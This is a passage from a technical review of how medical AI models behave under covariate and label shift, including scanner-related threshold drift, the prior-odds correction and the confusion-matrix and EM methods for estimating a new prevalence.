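Calibration can no longer be judged on a test set that has been rebalanced to keep prevalence fixed. In the earlier age example, 4% of younger patients and 24% of older ones had pneumonia, and prevalence rose from 10% to 18% when older patients became 70% of the total. To bring it back to 10%, a researcher must discard about half of the pneumonia cases. Only 14% of the remaining older patients and 2% of the younger ones then have the disease. A model that was perfectly calibrated before the cases were discarded still outputs 24% and 4%,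 so it appears to overestimate risk by about three quarters. Discarding cases also changes P(Y|X), so the test set strictly no longer contains a covariate shift. A sensible compromise is to compare accuracy on the balanced set and check calibration on the unbalanced one.

### Holding out a hospital

Netzer, Eith and colleagues (2023), in *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system*, trained a model on 806 prostate examinations from Heidelberg and tested it on 250 further examinations from Heidelberg, 250 from Düsseldorf and 140 from a public dataset. They included nearly equal numbers of examinations with and without cancer in each test set, to measure how well the model separates cancer from non-cancer whatever the local prevalence.

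The AUROC was 0.87 at Heidelberg, 0.80 at Düsseldorf and 0.82 on the public data. The differences were not statistically significant, but a real difference can easily go undetected in sets of this size. When the researchers reset the threshold in each set to catch at least 90% of cancers, specificity was 71% at Heidelberg and significantly lower, at about 50%, in the other two. They concluded that each institution needs its own threshold.

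Testing on a held-out hospital is more realistic than resampling, but it makes the cause of any change in performance harder to identify, since patients, equipment, referral habits and labelling can all differ. All the scanners in this study came from one manufacturer, which limits the difference in equipment. The biopsies differed more, since besides sampling the visible lesions, Heidelberg took a median of 25 systematic samples per patient and Düsseldorf took 12. A biopsy with fewer samples may miss a cancer, and a correct alert would then count as a false positive.

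Often the new hospital has no diagnoses yet, only inputs. Ulichney and Coston estimate performance there by combining their weights for covariate shift and missing diagnoses, described earlier, with a prediction of the model's loss. Let m(x) be the loss that a separate model predicts for a patient with input x, and L the actual loss for a patient whose diagnosis is known. Then

estimated loss = average of m(x) at the new hospital + weighted average of [L − m(x)] among tested patients at the old one.

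The second term corrects the first, using the errors that m(x) makes on patients with known diagnoses. A mistake in m(x) greatly affects the estimate only if the weights are also wrong.

Their 2026 study trained a model at one hospital in the eICU database and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnic mix. In the first experiment, the patients' inputs were real, but the outcomes and the decisions about whom to test were simulated, so the model's true error was known. The combined estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Its advantage in total error was less clear, because a method that corrected only for covariate shift did about as well at one hospital, and a method that corrected only for missing labels did about as well at another.

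The second experiment used four real outcomes, such as a raised level of troponin, a marker of heart damage. These were known only for patients whose doctors had ordered the test in the first 12 or 24 hours. For BNP, a marker of heart strain, the error observed at the old hospital was well below the combined estimate for two of the three new ones. Nobody knows the true error at the new hospitals, so we can't tell which figure is right. In simulations where Ulichney and Coston changed P(Y|X), every estimator, including their own, became more biased as the change grew.

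### Splitting by time

Training a model on earlier patients and testing it on later ones mimics how a hospital would use it. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) did this with six sources of medical data in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*. For each simulated deployment date, they trained a model on the data up to then and tested it on every later period. They compared the results with those from the usual random split of patients from all years into training and test sets. Models evaluated with the random split mostly had higher AUROCs than any model that developers could have deployed by the simulated date, because a random split lets a model learn from future patients.

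Which model performs best can also depend on how the data are split. In registry data on breast, colon and lung cancer, a neural network matched or beat the other models on the random split, but plain logistic regression overtook it once the models were 30 years old for breast cancer, 5 for colon cancer and 4 for lung cancer.

A split by time picks up changes in record-keeping as well as in patients. The lung cancer registry introduced new fields on the extent of disease in 1988, and AUROC jumped. It removed them in 2003, and several models that had relied on them deteriorated sharply. Zhou and colleagues warn that inputs, labels and patterns of missing data may all change at once, so a drop in performance over time doesn't identify covariate shift. Their results for chest X-rays from 2010 to 2018 were fairly stable, but that archive dates each film only to within a three-year range, which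 would smooth out any sudden change.

### Corrupting the inputs

Artificial corruption gives the tightest control, because each patient serves as their own comparison. Prevalence and labels stay the same, and researchers can increase the corruption in steps until performance breaks down. In *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts*, Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert (2024) added seven levels of noise to 25 brain scans, rotated the same scans by between 10 and 90 degrees, and blanked out random rectangles in 59 kidney scans. To test a natural shift, they trained a network on abdominal CT scans and tested it on MRI. The task was to outline organs and tumours, not to make a diagnosis.

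A corrupted image may no longer match its label. If a blank rectangle covers the tumour, the scan is still labelled diseased although the disease is no longer visible, so P(Y|X) has changed. The corruption may also be unrealistic. A model that copes with random noise may still fail when a manufacturer changes how its scanners process images, and hospitals are more likely to encounter that change than random noise.

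### Threshold drift across scanners

*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) is the standard demonstration of how a new scanner affects a threshold. The researchers trained a network to detect breast cancer in screening images and set its threshold on 3,221 cases from a Hologic scanner so that sensitivity equalled specificity. They then applied the same threshold to about 4,000 cases from each of three other manufacturers' scanners.

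The AUROC held up on all three scanners, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially. Some summary measures can miss this shift. For example, Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is the same for a sensitivity and specificity of 80% each as for 95% and 65%, but the second pair means 75% more false alerts. Correction raised the index from 0.30 to 0.65 on the IMS Giotto scanner, but left it at about 0.60 on the Siemens scanner and 0.64 on the GE scanner, although the balance had shifted there too.

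Their correction, unsupervised prediction alignment, needs no diagnoses. It works in three steps:

1. Collect the model's scores on the old scanner and on the new one.
2. Match the two distributions, so that the 90th percentile on the new scanner corresponds to the 90th percentile on the old one, and likewise for other percentiles.
3. Replace each later score from the new scanner with the matching old-scanner score, and keep the original threshold.

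The correction largely restored the balance on all three scanners, and 500 cases from the new scanner and 1,000 from the old one were enough for stable results. In one comparison, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the original scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software update by sharpening the images, which abruptly changed the balance. Alignment based on the previous two weeks of images soon restored it. Alignment preserves the order of the scores, so it can't help if the model has become worse at ranking cases.

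Alignment also assumes that prevalence is roughly the same on both scanners. The pneumonia model raises 180 alerts per 1,000 patients when prevalence is 10%. If an outbreak raised prevalence to 17.5%, the model should raise about 240, but alignment would reduce the number to 180, and some of the lost alerts would have been correct. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) addresses this by first separating prevalence shift from changes in the images.

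Threshold drift has since appeared in screening services. For *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a Google system at 12 National Health Service sites in 2023–24 without letting it influence care. They had set its threshold on images from around 2016. The AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, but the system flagged 11.3% of women at one of the two screening services and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

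New equipment probably caused part of the increase. In the older data, the system flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. The mix of patients also changed over the eight years, so the scanner may not explain the whole increase.

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied a commercial system to 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. They first chose the best single threshold for all three mammography devices together, then the best threshold for each device.

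| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 74 | 21 | 35 |
| Median score, out of 100 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Sensitivity, common threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Specificity, common threshold | 76.9% | 77.6% | 95.4% |
| Sensitivity, own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Specificity, own threshold | 87.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% |

With the common threshold, overall sensitivity was 83.8%, but the system missed 12 of the 35 cancers on the Philips device. With a separate threshold for that device, it still missed eight. It may miss a larger share in new patients, because Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same patients they used to evaluate them. They suspect that the system was trained on too few Philips images, since the manufacturer reports using mostly Siemens, GE and Hologic devices. If so, changing the threshold would only partly fix the problem.

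### A locally trained model as a ceiling

A low score at a new site may mean that the model has failed to transfer, or that the patients there are harder to diagnose. Training a second model on the new site's data helps to separate these explanations. If the second model scores much higher, the original has missed patterns that can be learned from that site's data, but if it scores no higher, the original may already be close to the best performance the inputs allow.

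Ali, Müller and colleagues (2026) provide such a comparison for scanned film and digital mammograms in *Performance of federated versus centralized learning for mammography classification*. They trained networks to classify lesions as benign or malignant. They trained one on both collections through federated learning, in which each site trains on its own images and shares only the model's parameters. The table shows the AUROCs for ResNet-50, a standard network.

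| Training images | Film test set | Digital test set | Both test sets combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film only | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Digital only | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Both, pooled | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Both, federated | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The AUROC of the network trained on digital images fell from 0.96 on digital images to 0.52 on film, little better than chance. A network trained on film reached only 0.73 on film. Compared with that result, about 0.21 of the 0.44 drop was a failure to transfer, and the rest reflects a harder test set. The 0.73 may be too low a benchmark, because the film collection provided only 2,864 images for training and validation, against 16,370 digital ones.

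Film and digital images also differ in more than appearance, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss is due to the change of medium alone. In the test sets, 39% of the film lesions were malignant but only 12% of the digital ones. Ali and colleagues also created the digital labels by converting radiologists' suspicion scores to benign or malignant, so "malignant" may not mean quite the same thing in both collections.

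### Why a stable average can hide a failing group

The digital-only network had an AUROC of 0.93 on the combined test set, although it was close to useless on film. Film made up about 15% of the images, but it counted for even less in the AUROC, which compares every malignant lesion with every benign one. The combined set contains 1,504 malignant and 8,083 benign lesions, or about 12.2 million pairs. Only 548 × 855 of these, less than 4%, compare two film lesions. Another 33% compare a malignant film lesion with a benign digital one. A network can get many of those right by giving film higher scores in general, even if it cannot recognise cancer on film.

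The federated network also had a combined AUROC of 0.93. At the fixed threshold of 0.5, it caught 86% of malignant film lesions, but only 42% of the film lesions it flagged were malignant, barely more than the 39% a doctor would get by flagging every one. Reporting results for each group at the threshold the hospital will use makes this problem immediately visible.

Measuring performance in each group requires enough diseased patients. With 35 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on the Philips device ran from 48% to 81%. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a screening study needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, to estimate sensitivity to within five percentage points.

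## Label shift: the frequency of each diagnosis changes

The proportion of patients with diagnosis y is p_dev(y) in the development population and p_dep(y) in the deployment population. In label shift, these proportions differ for some diagnoses, but the distribution of inputs among patients with a given diagnosis, P(X|Y = y), is the same in both populations. A researcher could therefore imitate the deployment population using only development data, by drawing patients at random within each diagnosis and adjusting the number drawn to match p_dep(y).

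In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) describe a model trained on data in which 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. From August, the model flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. They ask what the real rate of pneumonia is in January and whether the model is still accurate.

Label shift can also come from the way researchers assemble the training data. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the example of a case-control study in which half the participants have the disease, however common it is in the population. Dockès and colleagues consider this source of label shift more common than a real change in prevalence.

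### Predictive values under changed prevalence

At a fixed threshold, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC depend only on how the model's scores are distributed within each diagnosis. Label shift doesn't change those distributions, so all three stay the same.

The predictive values also depend on how common the disease is. Write Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and q for prevalence. By Bayes' rule, the chance of disease after an alert is

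PPV = Se · q / [Se · q + (1 − Sp) · (1 − q)].

The table applies this to the running model, with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 18 | 90 | 270 |
| False alerts | 98 | 90 | 70 |
| Missed cases | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Positive predictive value | 16% | 50% | 79% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.5% |

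Accuracy is 90% at all three prevalences, because sensitivity and specificity happen to be equal. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would not notice that the share of alerts that were correct had fallen from one in two to about one in six.

### Correcting a predicted probability

Calibration fails for the same reason. For a patient with film x, Bayes' rule gives the odds of disease in the deployment population as

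P_dep(Y = 1|x) / P_dep(Y = 0|x) = [q_dep / (1 − q_dep)] · [P(x|Y = 1) / P(x|Y = 0)].

The same equation holds in the development population, with q_dev in place of q_dep. The last factor, the likelihood ratio of the film, is the same in both because P(X|Y) has not changed. Dividing one equation by the other removes it:

new odds = old odds × [q_dep / (1 − q_dep)] / [q_dev / (1 − q_dev)].

A score of 0.50 means odds of 1 to 1. If prevalence falls from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 2% (odds of 1 to 49), the correction multiplies the odds by 9/49. The new odds are 9 to 49, which is a probability of 9/58, or about 0.16.

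| Original score, at 10% prevalence | Corrected for 2% | Corrected for 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

With more than two diagnoses, Saerens and colleagues multiply each predicted probability by the ratio of that diagnosis's new frequency to its old one, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so it never changes their ranking, but it does change which patients cross a threshold. If doctors want an alert whenever the risk of pneumonia is at least 10%, the matching uncorrected score is 0.10 at the old prevalence, 0.38 at a prevalence of 2% and 0.03 at 30%. Sensitivity and specificity also change, because the hospital has in effect moved the cut-off on the uncorrected score.

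Dockès and colleagues point out that the correction may matter little when the model separates the classes well. For example, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.995 when prevalence falls to 2%. The correction can matter a great deal for less certain models. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (2026), a correction of this type cut the average gap between mean predicted risk and observed frequency from 0.251 to 0.014.

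### Estimating the new prevalence from alerts

The formula needs the new prevalence, which a hospital may not know until laboratory results come back. Under label shift it can estimate the figure from the model's outputs alone. Lipton and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Run the model on development patients who played no part in training, and record how often it raises an alert in those with pneumonia and in those without.
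2. Run it on the new patients, whose diagnoses nobody knows yet, and record the share who get an alert.
3. Find the prevalence at which the alert rates from the old patients would produce that share.

If a is the share of new patients with an alert, then a = Se · q + (1 − Sp) · (1 − q), and therefore

q = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

If the pneumonia model flags 26% of the new patients, the estimated prevalence is (0.26 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.16 / 0.80 = 20%. As a check, at that prevalence 200 of every 1,000 patients would have pneumonia. The model would flag 180 of them and 80 of the other 800, for a total of 260, or 26%.

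The true prevalence can also be higher than the share of patients the model flags. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model in Lipton and colleagues' example flags 60% of patients who have the disease and 0.04% of those who don't. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it would flag 0.1% of all patients, as it did in the autumn. When it flags 5%, the prevalence is about 8%.

With several diagnoses, the alert rates form a confusion matrix C, where C_ij is the probability that the model outputs diagnosis i for a patient who has diagnosis j. If the vector **a** holds the share of new patients who receive each output and **q** holds the unknown frequencies of the diagnoses, then **a** = C**q**, so **q** = C⁻¹**a**.

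Epidemiologists used a version of this method in the 1960s, and in 2002 Saerens and colleagues described it as the standard one. Lipton and colleagues proved that its estimates converge on the true frequencies as the data grow, and derived limits on the error. The method can be used even with a biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated model, because the confusion matrix accounts for the model's mistakes.

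However, a weak model makes the estimate imprecise, because the formula divides by Se + Sp − 1. That divisor is 0.80 for the running model. With 1,000 new patients, the 95% margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points for the 26% alert rate and about 3.4 for the estimated prevalence. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the divisor would be 0.20 and the estimate would be 20%, give or take 15 points.

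Errors in the matrix add to this. At a prevalence of 2%, the example model flags 11.6% of patients. If the validation data had given a specificity of 88% instead of 90%, the estimated prevalence would be −0.5%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining a model. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) treats both the matrix and the new frequencies as uncertain, so its estimate is an interval rather than a single number.

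### Estimating the new prevalence from scores

The method that Saerens and colleagues introduced uses the scores themselves. It is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting a statistical model when some of the data, here the diagnoses, are missing. It works as follows:

1. Take the old prevalence as the first estimate.
2. Correct every new patient's score with the prior-odds formula, as if the current estimate were the true prevalence.
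3. Average the corrected scores, and take the result as the next estimate.
4. Repeat the correction and the averaging until the estimate stops changing.

If the prevalence estimate is right, the corrected scores are calibrated and their average equals the prevalence. If the estimate is too low, the average is higher than the estimate, so the next estimate is higher.

The earlier outbreak example illustrates the procedure. The model scores hazy films 0.40 and clear films 0.025, and both scores are correct when 10% of patients have pneumonia. During the outbreak, 250 of 1,000 films are hazy and 175 patients have pneumonia, but the hospital knows only the number of hazy films.

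| Round | Assumed prevalence | Corrected score, hazy film | Corrected score, clear film | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.400 | 0.025 | 11.9% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.447 | 0.030 | 13.4% |
| 3 | 13.4% | 0.482 | 0.035 | 14.7% |
| Last | 17.5% | 0.560 | 0.047 | 17.5% |

After about a dozen rounds, the estimate is within 0.1 percentage points of the true prevalence of 17.5%, and the score for a hazy film has risen to the correct 56%. The plain average of the original scores, 11.9%, is too low because those scores are based on the old prevalence. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) gives the same explanation for why a model fitted at low prevalence underestimates prevalence when it is higher.

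Inverting the confusion matrix also gives 17.5% here, because the model has only two possible scores. When scores vary more, the matrix counts patients scored 0.55 and 0.95 as the same alert, while EM uses the difference. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) attributes EM's greater precision to this extra detail. In the paper's tests on simulated data and everyday images, EM's mean squared error was between a half and a tenth of the matrix methods'. The paper also notes that the function EM maximises is concave, so EM cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum, which Saerens and colleagues had thought possible.

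EM is precise, but it needs calibrated scores. Garg and colleagues prove that EM converges on the right answer if the scores are calibrated and the confusion matrix is invertible. Calibration here means that, among patients who receive the same full set of predicted probabilities, each diagnosis occurs as often as predicted. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that weaker forms of calibration are not enough and that the model must also be reasonably accurate, a condition that Saerens and colleagues stated but later papers seldom mention.

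The old prevalence that an analyst enters as the starting point for EM can also cause an error. Suppose a network's scores average 13% in development, where 10% of patients have pneumonia. If the analyst enters 10%, the first round of EM on an unchanged population will give 13%, and later rounds will move further from 10%. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that EM returns the old prevalence in an unchanged population only if the analyst enters the average score, here 13%. The paper found that entering the observed frequency could make the corrected predictions worse than the originals when calibration had left such a bias.

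### The conditions for both estimators

Both methods assume that P(X|Y) is fixed and need a model whose outputs distinguish the diagnoses. With two diagnoses, the matrix has no inverse if the model raises alerts equally often in sick and healthy patients. With more than two, the typical pattern of outputs for one diagnosis must not be a mixture of the patterns for the others. If a model responds the same way to bacterial and viral pneumonia, a hospital can estimate how many patients have either but not how many have each. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes. If the model never ranks a rare class first, they suggest using its probabilities instead of its final answers.

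Finally, the estimate requires that no new class appears. Suppose that pneumonia stays at 10%, but another 10% of patients arrive with an unfamiliar lung disease that the model flags as pneumonia 90% of the time. Among 1,000 patients, 90 alerts come from those with pneumonia, 90 from those with the new disease and 80 from the remaining 800. From these 260 alerts, the hospital would conclude that 20% of patients have pneumonia, as in the earlier example.

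A mismatch in the list of diagnoses can also occur in the opposite direction, when the standard used to label a group of patients lacks a diagnosis. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) studies a group whose annotation standard could not represent one tumour subtype. The estimation methods it tried did not reveal the missing subtype, and the researchers conclude that this information has to come from the documentation.

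When these conditions hold by design, the prevalence estimates are reasonable. Saerens and colleagues trained networks on three small medical datasets with equal numbers in each class, then removed patients from the test sets until prevalence was 20%. The average EM estimates were 24.8% for diabetes, 18.0% for breast cancer and 24.6% for liver disease. The confusion-matrix estimates were 31.3%, 26.2% and 21.5%, respectively.

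Real differences between hospitals are harder to correct for. Lu, Li and Evans (2025), in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, trained models on five studies of patients with suspected dengue, in which prevalence ranged from 16% to 61%, and applied each model to the other studies. Correcting the scores with the known prevalence improved the fit in 20 of 28 pairs. Estimates of the prevalence were unreliable. The median ratio of estimated to true prevalence was 1.28 for the confusion-matrix method and 1.20 for an EM-based method, and some confusion-matrix estimates were below 0 or above 100%. Averaging the uncorrected scores gave a median ratio of 1.02 but was also unreliable.

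The label shift assumption was unlikely to hold for these data. Age was one of the models' three inputs, and two of the studies enrolled only children while another enrolled only adults, so the ages of patients with dengue differed between studies regardless of how common dengue was.

### Milder disease in primary care

Most pneumonia patients in a hospital were ill enough for a doctor to send them there. A general practice also sees early and mild cases, which show less on X-rays. Pneumonia is rarer in general practice, but it also looks different, so the change in setting is not label shift. If prevalence is 2% and sensitivity drops from 90% to 70%, the model misses six cases per 1,000 patients instead of two, and the positive predictive value is 12.5% instead of 16%.

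*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example with a larger gap. A test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each in a study that compares clear-cut hospital cases with healthy controls. In the general population, the figures are 72% and 92%. At a prevalence of 10%, the chance of infection after a positive result is 78% using the study's figures but 50% using those for the general population. Adjusting for prevalence cannot close this gap, because both calculations already use the same prevalence.

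Their simulations also show that label shift is implausible for diseases diagnosed by a cut-off, such as diabetes, which doctors diagnose when blood glucose passes a set level. If glucose levels fall across a population, fewer people are above the cut-off, so prevalence falls. A larger share of those people are only just above it, where a small measurement error can change the result, so sensitivity falls too.

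Sensitivity and specificity do not change in the same direction for every test when patients are referred. The usual expectation is that sensitivity rises and specificity falls after referral, because referred patients have more pronounced disease and the healthy ones among them resemble the sick. Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, checked this for 13 tests, using 156 studies. For all seven signs and symptoms, such as loss of smell in COVID-19, estimated sensitivity was 3 to 30 percentage points higher before referral, although most of the confidence intervals overlapped. For faecal calprotectin, a stool marker of bowel inflammation, sensitivity was 7 to 11 points lower before referral, as expected, but specificity was 19 points lower at one cut-off and the same at the other. Rapid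 tests for streptococcus performed about equally well in both settings, as expected under label shift.

*Faecal calprotectin to detect inflammatory bowel disease* compares the test's sensitivity of 0.72 in one primary-care study with a pooled sensitivity of 0.95. The primary-care patients may have had milder disease, but their general practitioners may also have referred the most obvious cases without testing them.

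Larger reviews have also found that prevalence and accuracy often change together. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Rutjes and colleagues, 2013) covers 23 meta-analyses with 416 studies in total. Prevalence had a statistically significant association with sensitivity or specificity in eight of the meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where prevalence was higher, but sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) later found the same pattern for specificity, along with higher sensitivity at higher prevalence. Leeflang and colleagues think the mix of patients probably drives both prevalence and accuracy. A large difference in prevalence between two hospitals is therefore a reason to check whether P(X|Y) has changed too.

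### A different dominant cause

"Pneumonia" covers several diseases. Suppose a model detects 95% of bacterial cases and 75% of viral ones, and three quarters of the cases in the development data were bacterial. Its overall sensitivity is then 90%. If a viral wave reverses the proportions, sensitivity falls to 80%, even if the total number of pneumonia cases stays the same.

Whether this change counts as label shift depends on how finely the labels divide the patients. If the classes are "bacterial", "viral" and "none", it is a pure label shift, because the films within each class look the same as before. It is not label shift if the classes are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", because the films of pneumonia patients as a group have changed. Covariate shift similarly depends on which inputs the model receives.

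The same applies to patients without pneumonia. If more of them have heart failure, which can also cloud the lungs, specificity falls. Specificity rises if the test set contains many easy negatives. In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) warn that someone could use this to make a model look better than it is.

Developers can sometimes correct for such changes without labels for each subtype. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* assumes that every class consists of unknown subclasses and that only the frequencies of these subclasses change. It then estimates the new frequencies from unlabelled data. The method fails if the new population includes a subtype that the old one lacked.

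### An outbreak with a new strain

Whether an outbreak counts as label shift depends on how the disease looks and how the hospital records it. If a new strain produces the same range of films as the old ones, only the frequency of pneumonia has changed, and the label-shift correction applies. If its films look different and the hospital still records the diagnosis as pneumonia, P(X|Y) has changed. If the hospital records it as a separate diagnosis, the new diagnosis is an unknown class. The same patients could fall into either of the last two cases, depending on when the hospital adopts a new code.

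*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) cites COVID-19 as evidence that the symptoms of a known disease can change. It proposes a weaker assumption, which lets P(X|Y) change as long as each input x becomes more or less common by the same factor, h(x), in every class. This factor cancels from the likelihood ratio P(x|Y = 1) / P(x|Y = 0), so the prior-odds correction remains valid.

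The weaker assumption, that the likelihood ratio stays fixed, still holds when a hospital starts taking more films at the bedside, for example, provided that the share of bedside films is the same in patients with and without pneumonia. If the model catches fewer cases on bedside films, its sensitivity falls and the old confusion matrix gives the wrong prevalence. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) proves that, for two classes, EM still recovers the true prevalence if the likelihood ratio stays fixed and each score equals the true chance of disease for that film. A new strain usually breaks the weaker assumption as well, because it changes the films of patients with pneumonia but not those of other patients.

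### The objection from causes

Lasko and colleagues object that sites really differ in the prevalence of a disease's causes, rather than of the disease itself. The frequency of heart attacks, for example, varies between places because diet, genetics, exercise and medication vary. On this view, label shift treats the change as starting with the diagnosis, when it starts with these causes.

The correction still works if the causes of the disease affect the model's inputs only through the disease. Suppose more people in a town smoke, more of them get pneumonia as a result, and smoking has no other effect on their chest X-rays. The X-rays of patients with pneumonia then look the same as before, and so do those of patients without it. For a model that receives only the X-ray, this is label shift, and the prior-odds formula is exact.

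The correction fails if the model also receives smoking status, because smoking is now more common both in patients with pneumonia and in those without it. If the risk for a smoker with a given X-ray hasn't changed, this is covariate shift and the scores need no correction. The correction also fails if smoking itself marks the lungs, because the X-ray then shows signs of smoking as well as pneumonia. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that when an unrecorded factor affects both the input and the diagnosis, neither label shift nor covariate shift holds exactly, though label shift may still be a good approximation.

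In some of these cases, applying the formula separately to each group of patients is enough. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) covers populations in which the chance of disease at a given age changes but the overall prevalence does not. In the earlier age example, pneumonia affected 4% of patients under 65, 24% of older patients and 10% of patients overall. If an outbreak among younger patients and a vaccine for older ones brought both groups to 10%, the overall prevalence would still be 10%, and the ordinary correction would leave every score unchanged. The hospital can instead correct each age group with its own prevalence, provided that films look the same as before within each combination of age group and diagnosis. For a model that receives both film and age, a score of 0.50 then becomes 0.73 for a younger patient and 0.26 for an older one.

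## Testing a model under label shift

A researcher can build a test set with a pure label shift from a single archive of patients with confirmed diagnoses. The researcher chooses how many patients to take from each diagnosis, then selects them at random.

### Resampling by diagnosis

Suppose the archive holds 100 patients with pneumonia and 900 without, none of whom the model saw in training. The test has five steps:

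1. Sort the patients by confirmed diagnosis.
2. Choose a prevalence, say 2%, and draw patients at random within each diagnosis to match it, for instance 18 with pneumonia and 882 without.
3. Run the model at its usual threshold and record the measures of interest.
4. Return everyone to the archive and repeat the draw, often 1,000 times. Report the median result and the range that contains the middle 95%.
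5. Do the same at other plausible prevalences, such as 5%, 20% and 30%.

This isolates label shift by design. Let S = 1 for a patient who is drawn. Within a diagnosis every patient has the same chance of selection, whatever their film looks like, so P(S = 1|X, Y) = P(S = 1|Y). By Bayes' rule,

P(X|Y, S = 1) = P(X|Y) · P(S = 1|X, Y) / P(S = 1|Y) = P(X|Y).

Apart from sampling noise, the films within each diagnosis therefore look the same as in the archive. This fails if the researcher prefers clear-cut cases or discards ambiguous films, because selection then depends on X. If patients have several films each, the researcher should draw patients rather than films, because films of the same person resemble each other and treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

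With several diagnoses there is no single prevalence to vary. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, draw the whole set of class frequencies at random:

q ~ Dirichlet(αLπ),

where π holds the old frequencies, L is the number of classes and α controls the size of the shift. The draws centre on the old frequencies and spread out as α falls. If one of three diagnoses makes up 10% of the old data, the standard deviation of its new share is about 5 percentage points at α = 10, 15 at α = 1 and 26 at α = 0.1.

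An experiment on text classifiers rather than clinical models shows why a few draws of class frequencies are not enough to test a model under label shift. On a financial dataset, with 50 fixed sets of class frequencies, the calibration error of a commercial model called Jev grew by 1.7 percentage points more than a fine-tuned classifier's, a statistically significant difference. Averaged over 2,000 sets, the difference was at most one percentage point on every dataset.

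### A second hospital with another prevalence

A hospital where the disease is rarer also differs in other ways, so testing the model there is not a substitute for resampling. Researchers often use CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two public collections of chest X-rays, to test models across hospitals. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) lists differences between the two collections in scanner, prevalence and population.

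Prevalence figures from different datasets may not be comparable, because the datasets may define a condition differently. *Systematic benchmark of reduced-lead configurations for 12-lead ECG reconstruction* compares two collections of electrocardiograms, PTB-XL and Chapman. Heart attacks account for 25.1% of PTB-XL and 4.3% of Chapman, while thickened heart muscle accounts for 12.2% of PTB-XL and 23.5% of Chapman. Chapman's figure for thickened heart muscle is higher partly because it also counts patients who meet a voltage criterion.

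For both conditions, the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 0.50–0.70 on PTB-XL but about 0.28–0.33 on Chapman. Lower prevalence could explain some of the fall for heart attacks but not the fall for thickened muscle, because F1 rises with prevalence when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The differing definitions are an obvious alternative explanation.

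### The limit set by few positive cases

Sensitivity is measured only on patients who have the disease, so a test set with a realistically low prevalence has few patients to measure it on. If the true sensitivity is 90%, an estimate from 100 pneumonia patients has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With the 18 pneumonia patients in the test set with 2% prevalence, the margin is about 14 points. Drawing the same patients repeatedly makes the test set larger but adds no information.

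The RARE25 challenge used this kind of test for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) report how 11 teams' models performed on 23,176 images without neoplasia (cancer or its early forms) and 3,232 with it. They also made 1,000 resampled test sets, each with all the non-neoplastic images and one neoplastic image for every 100 of them.

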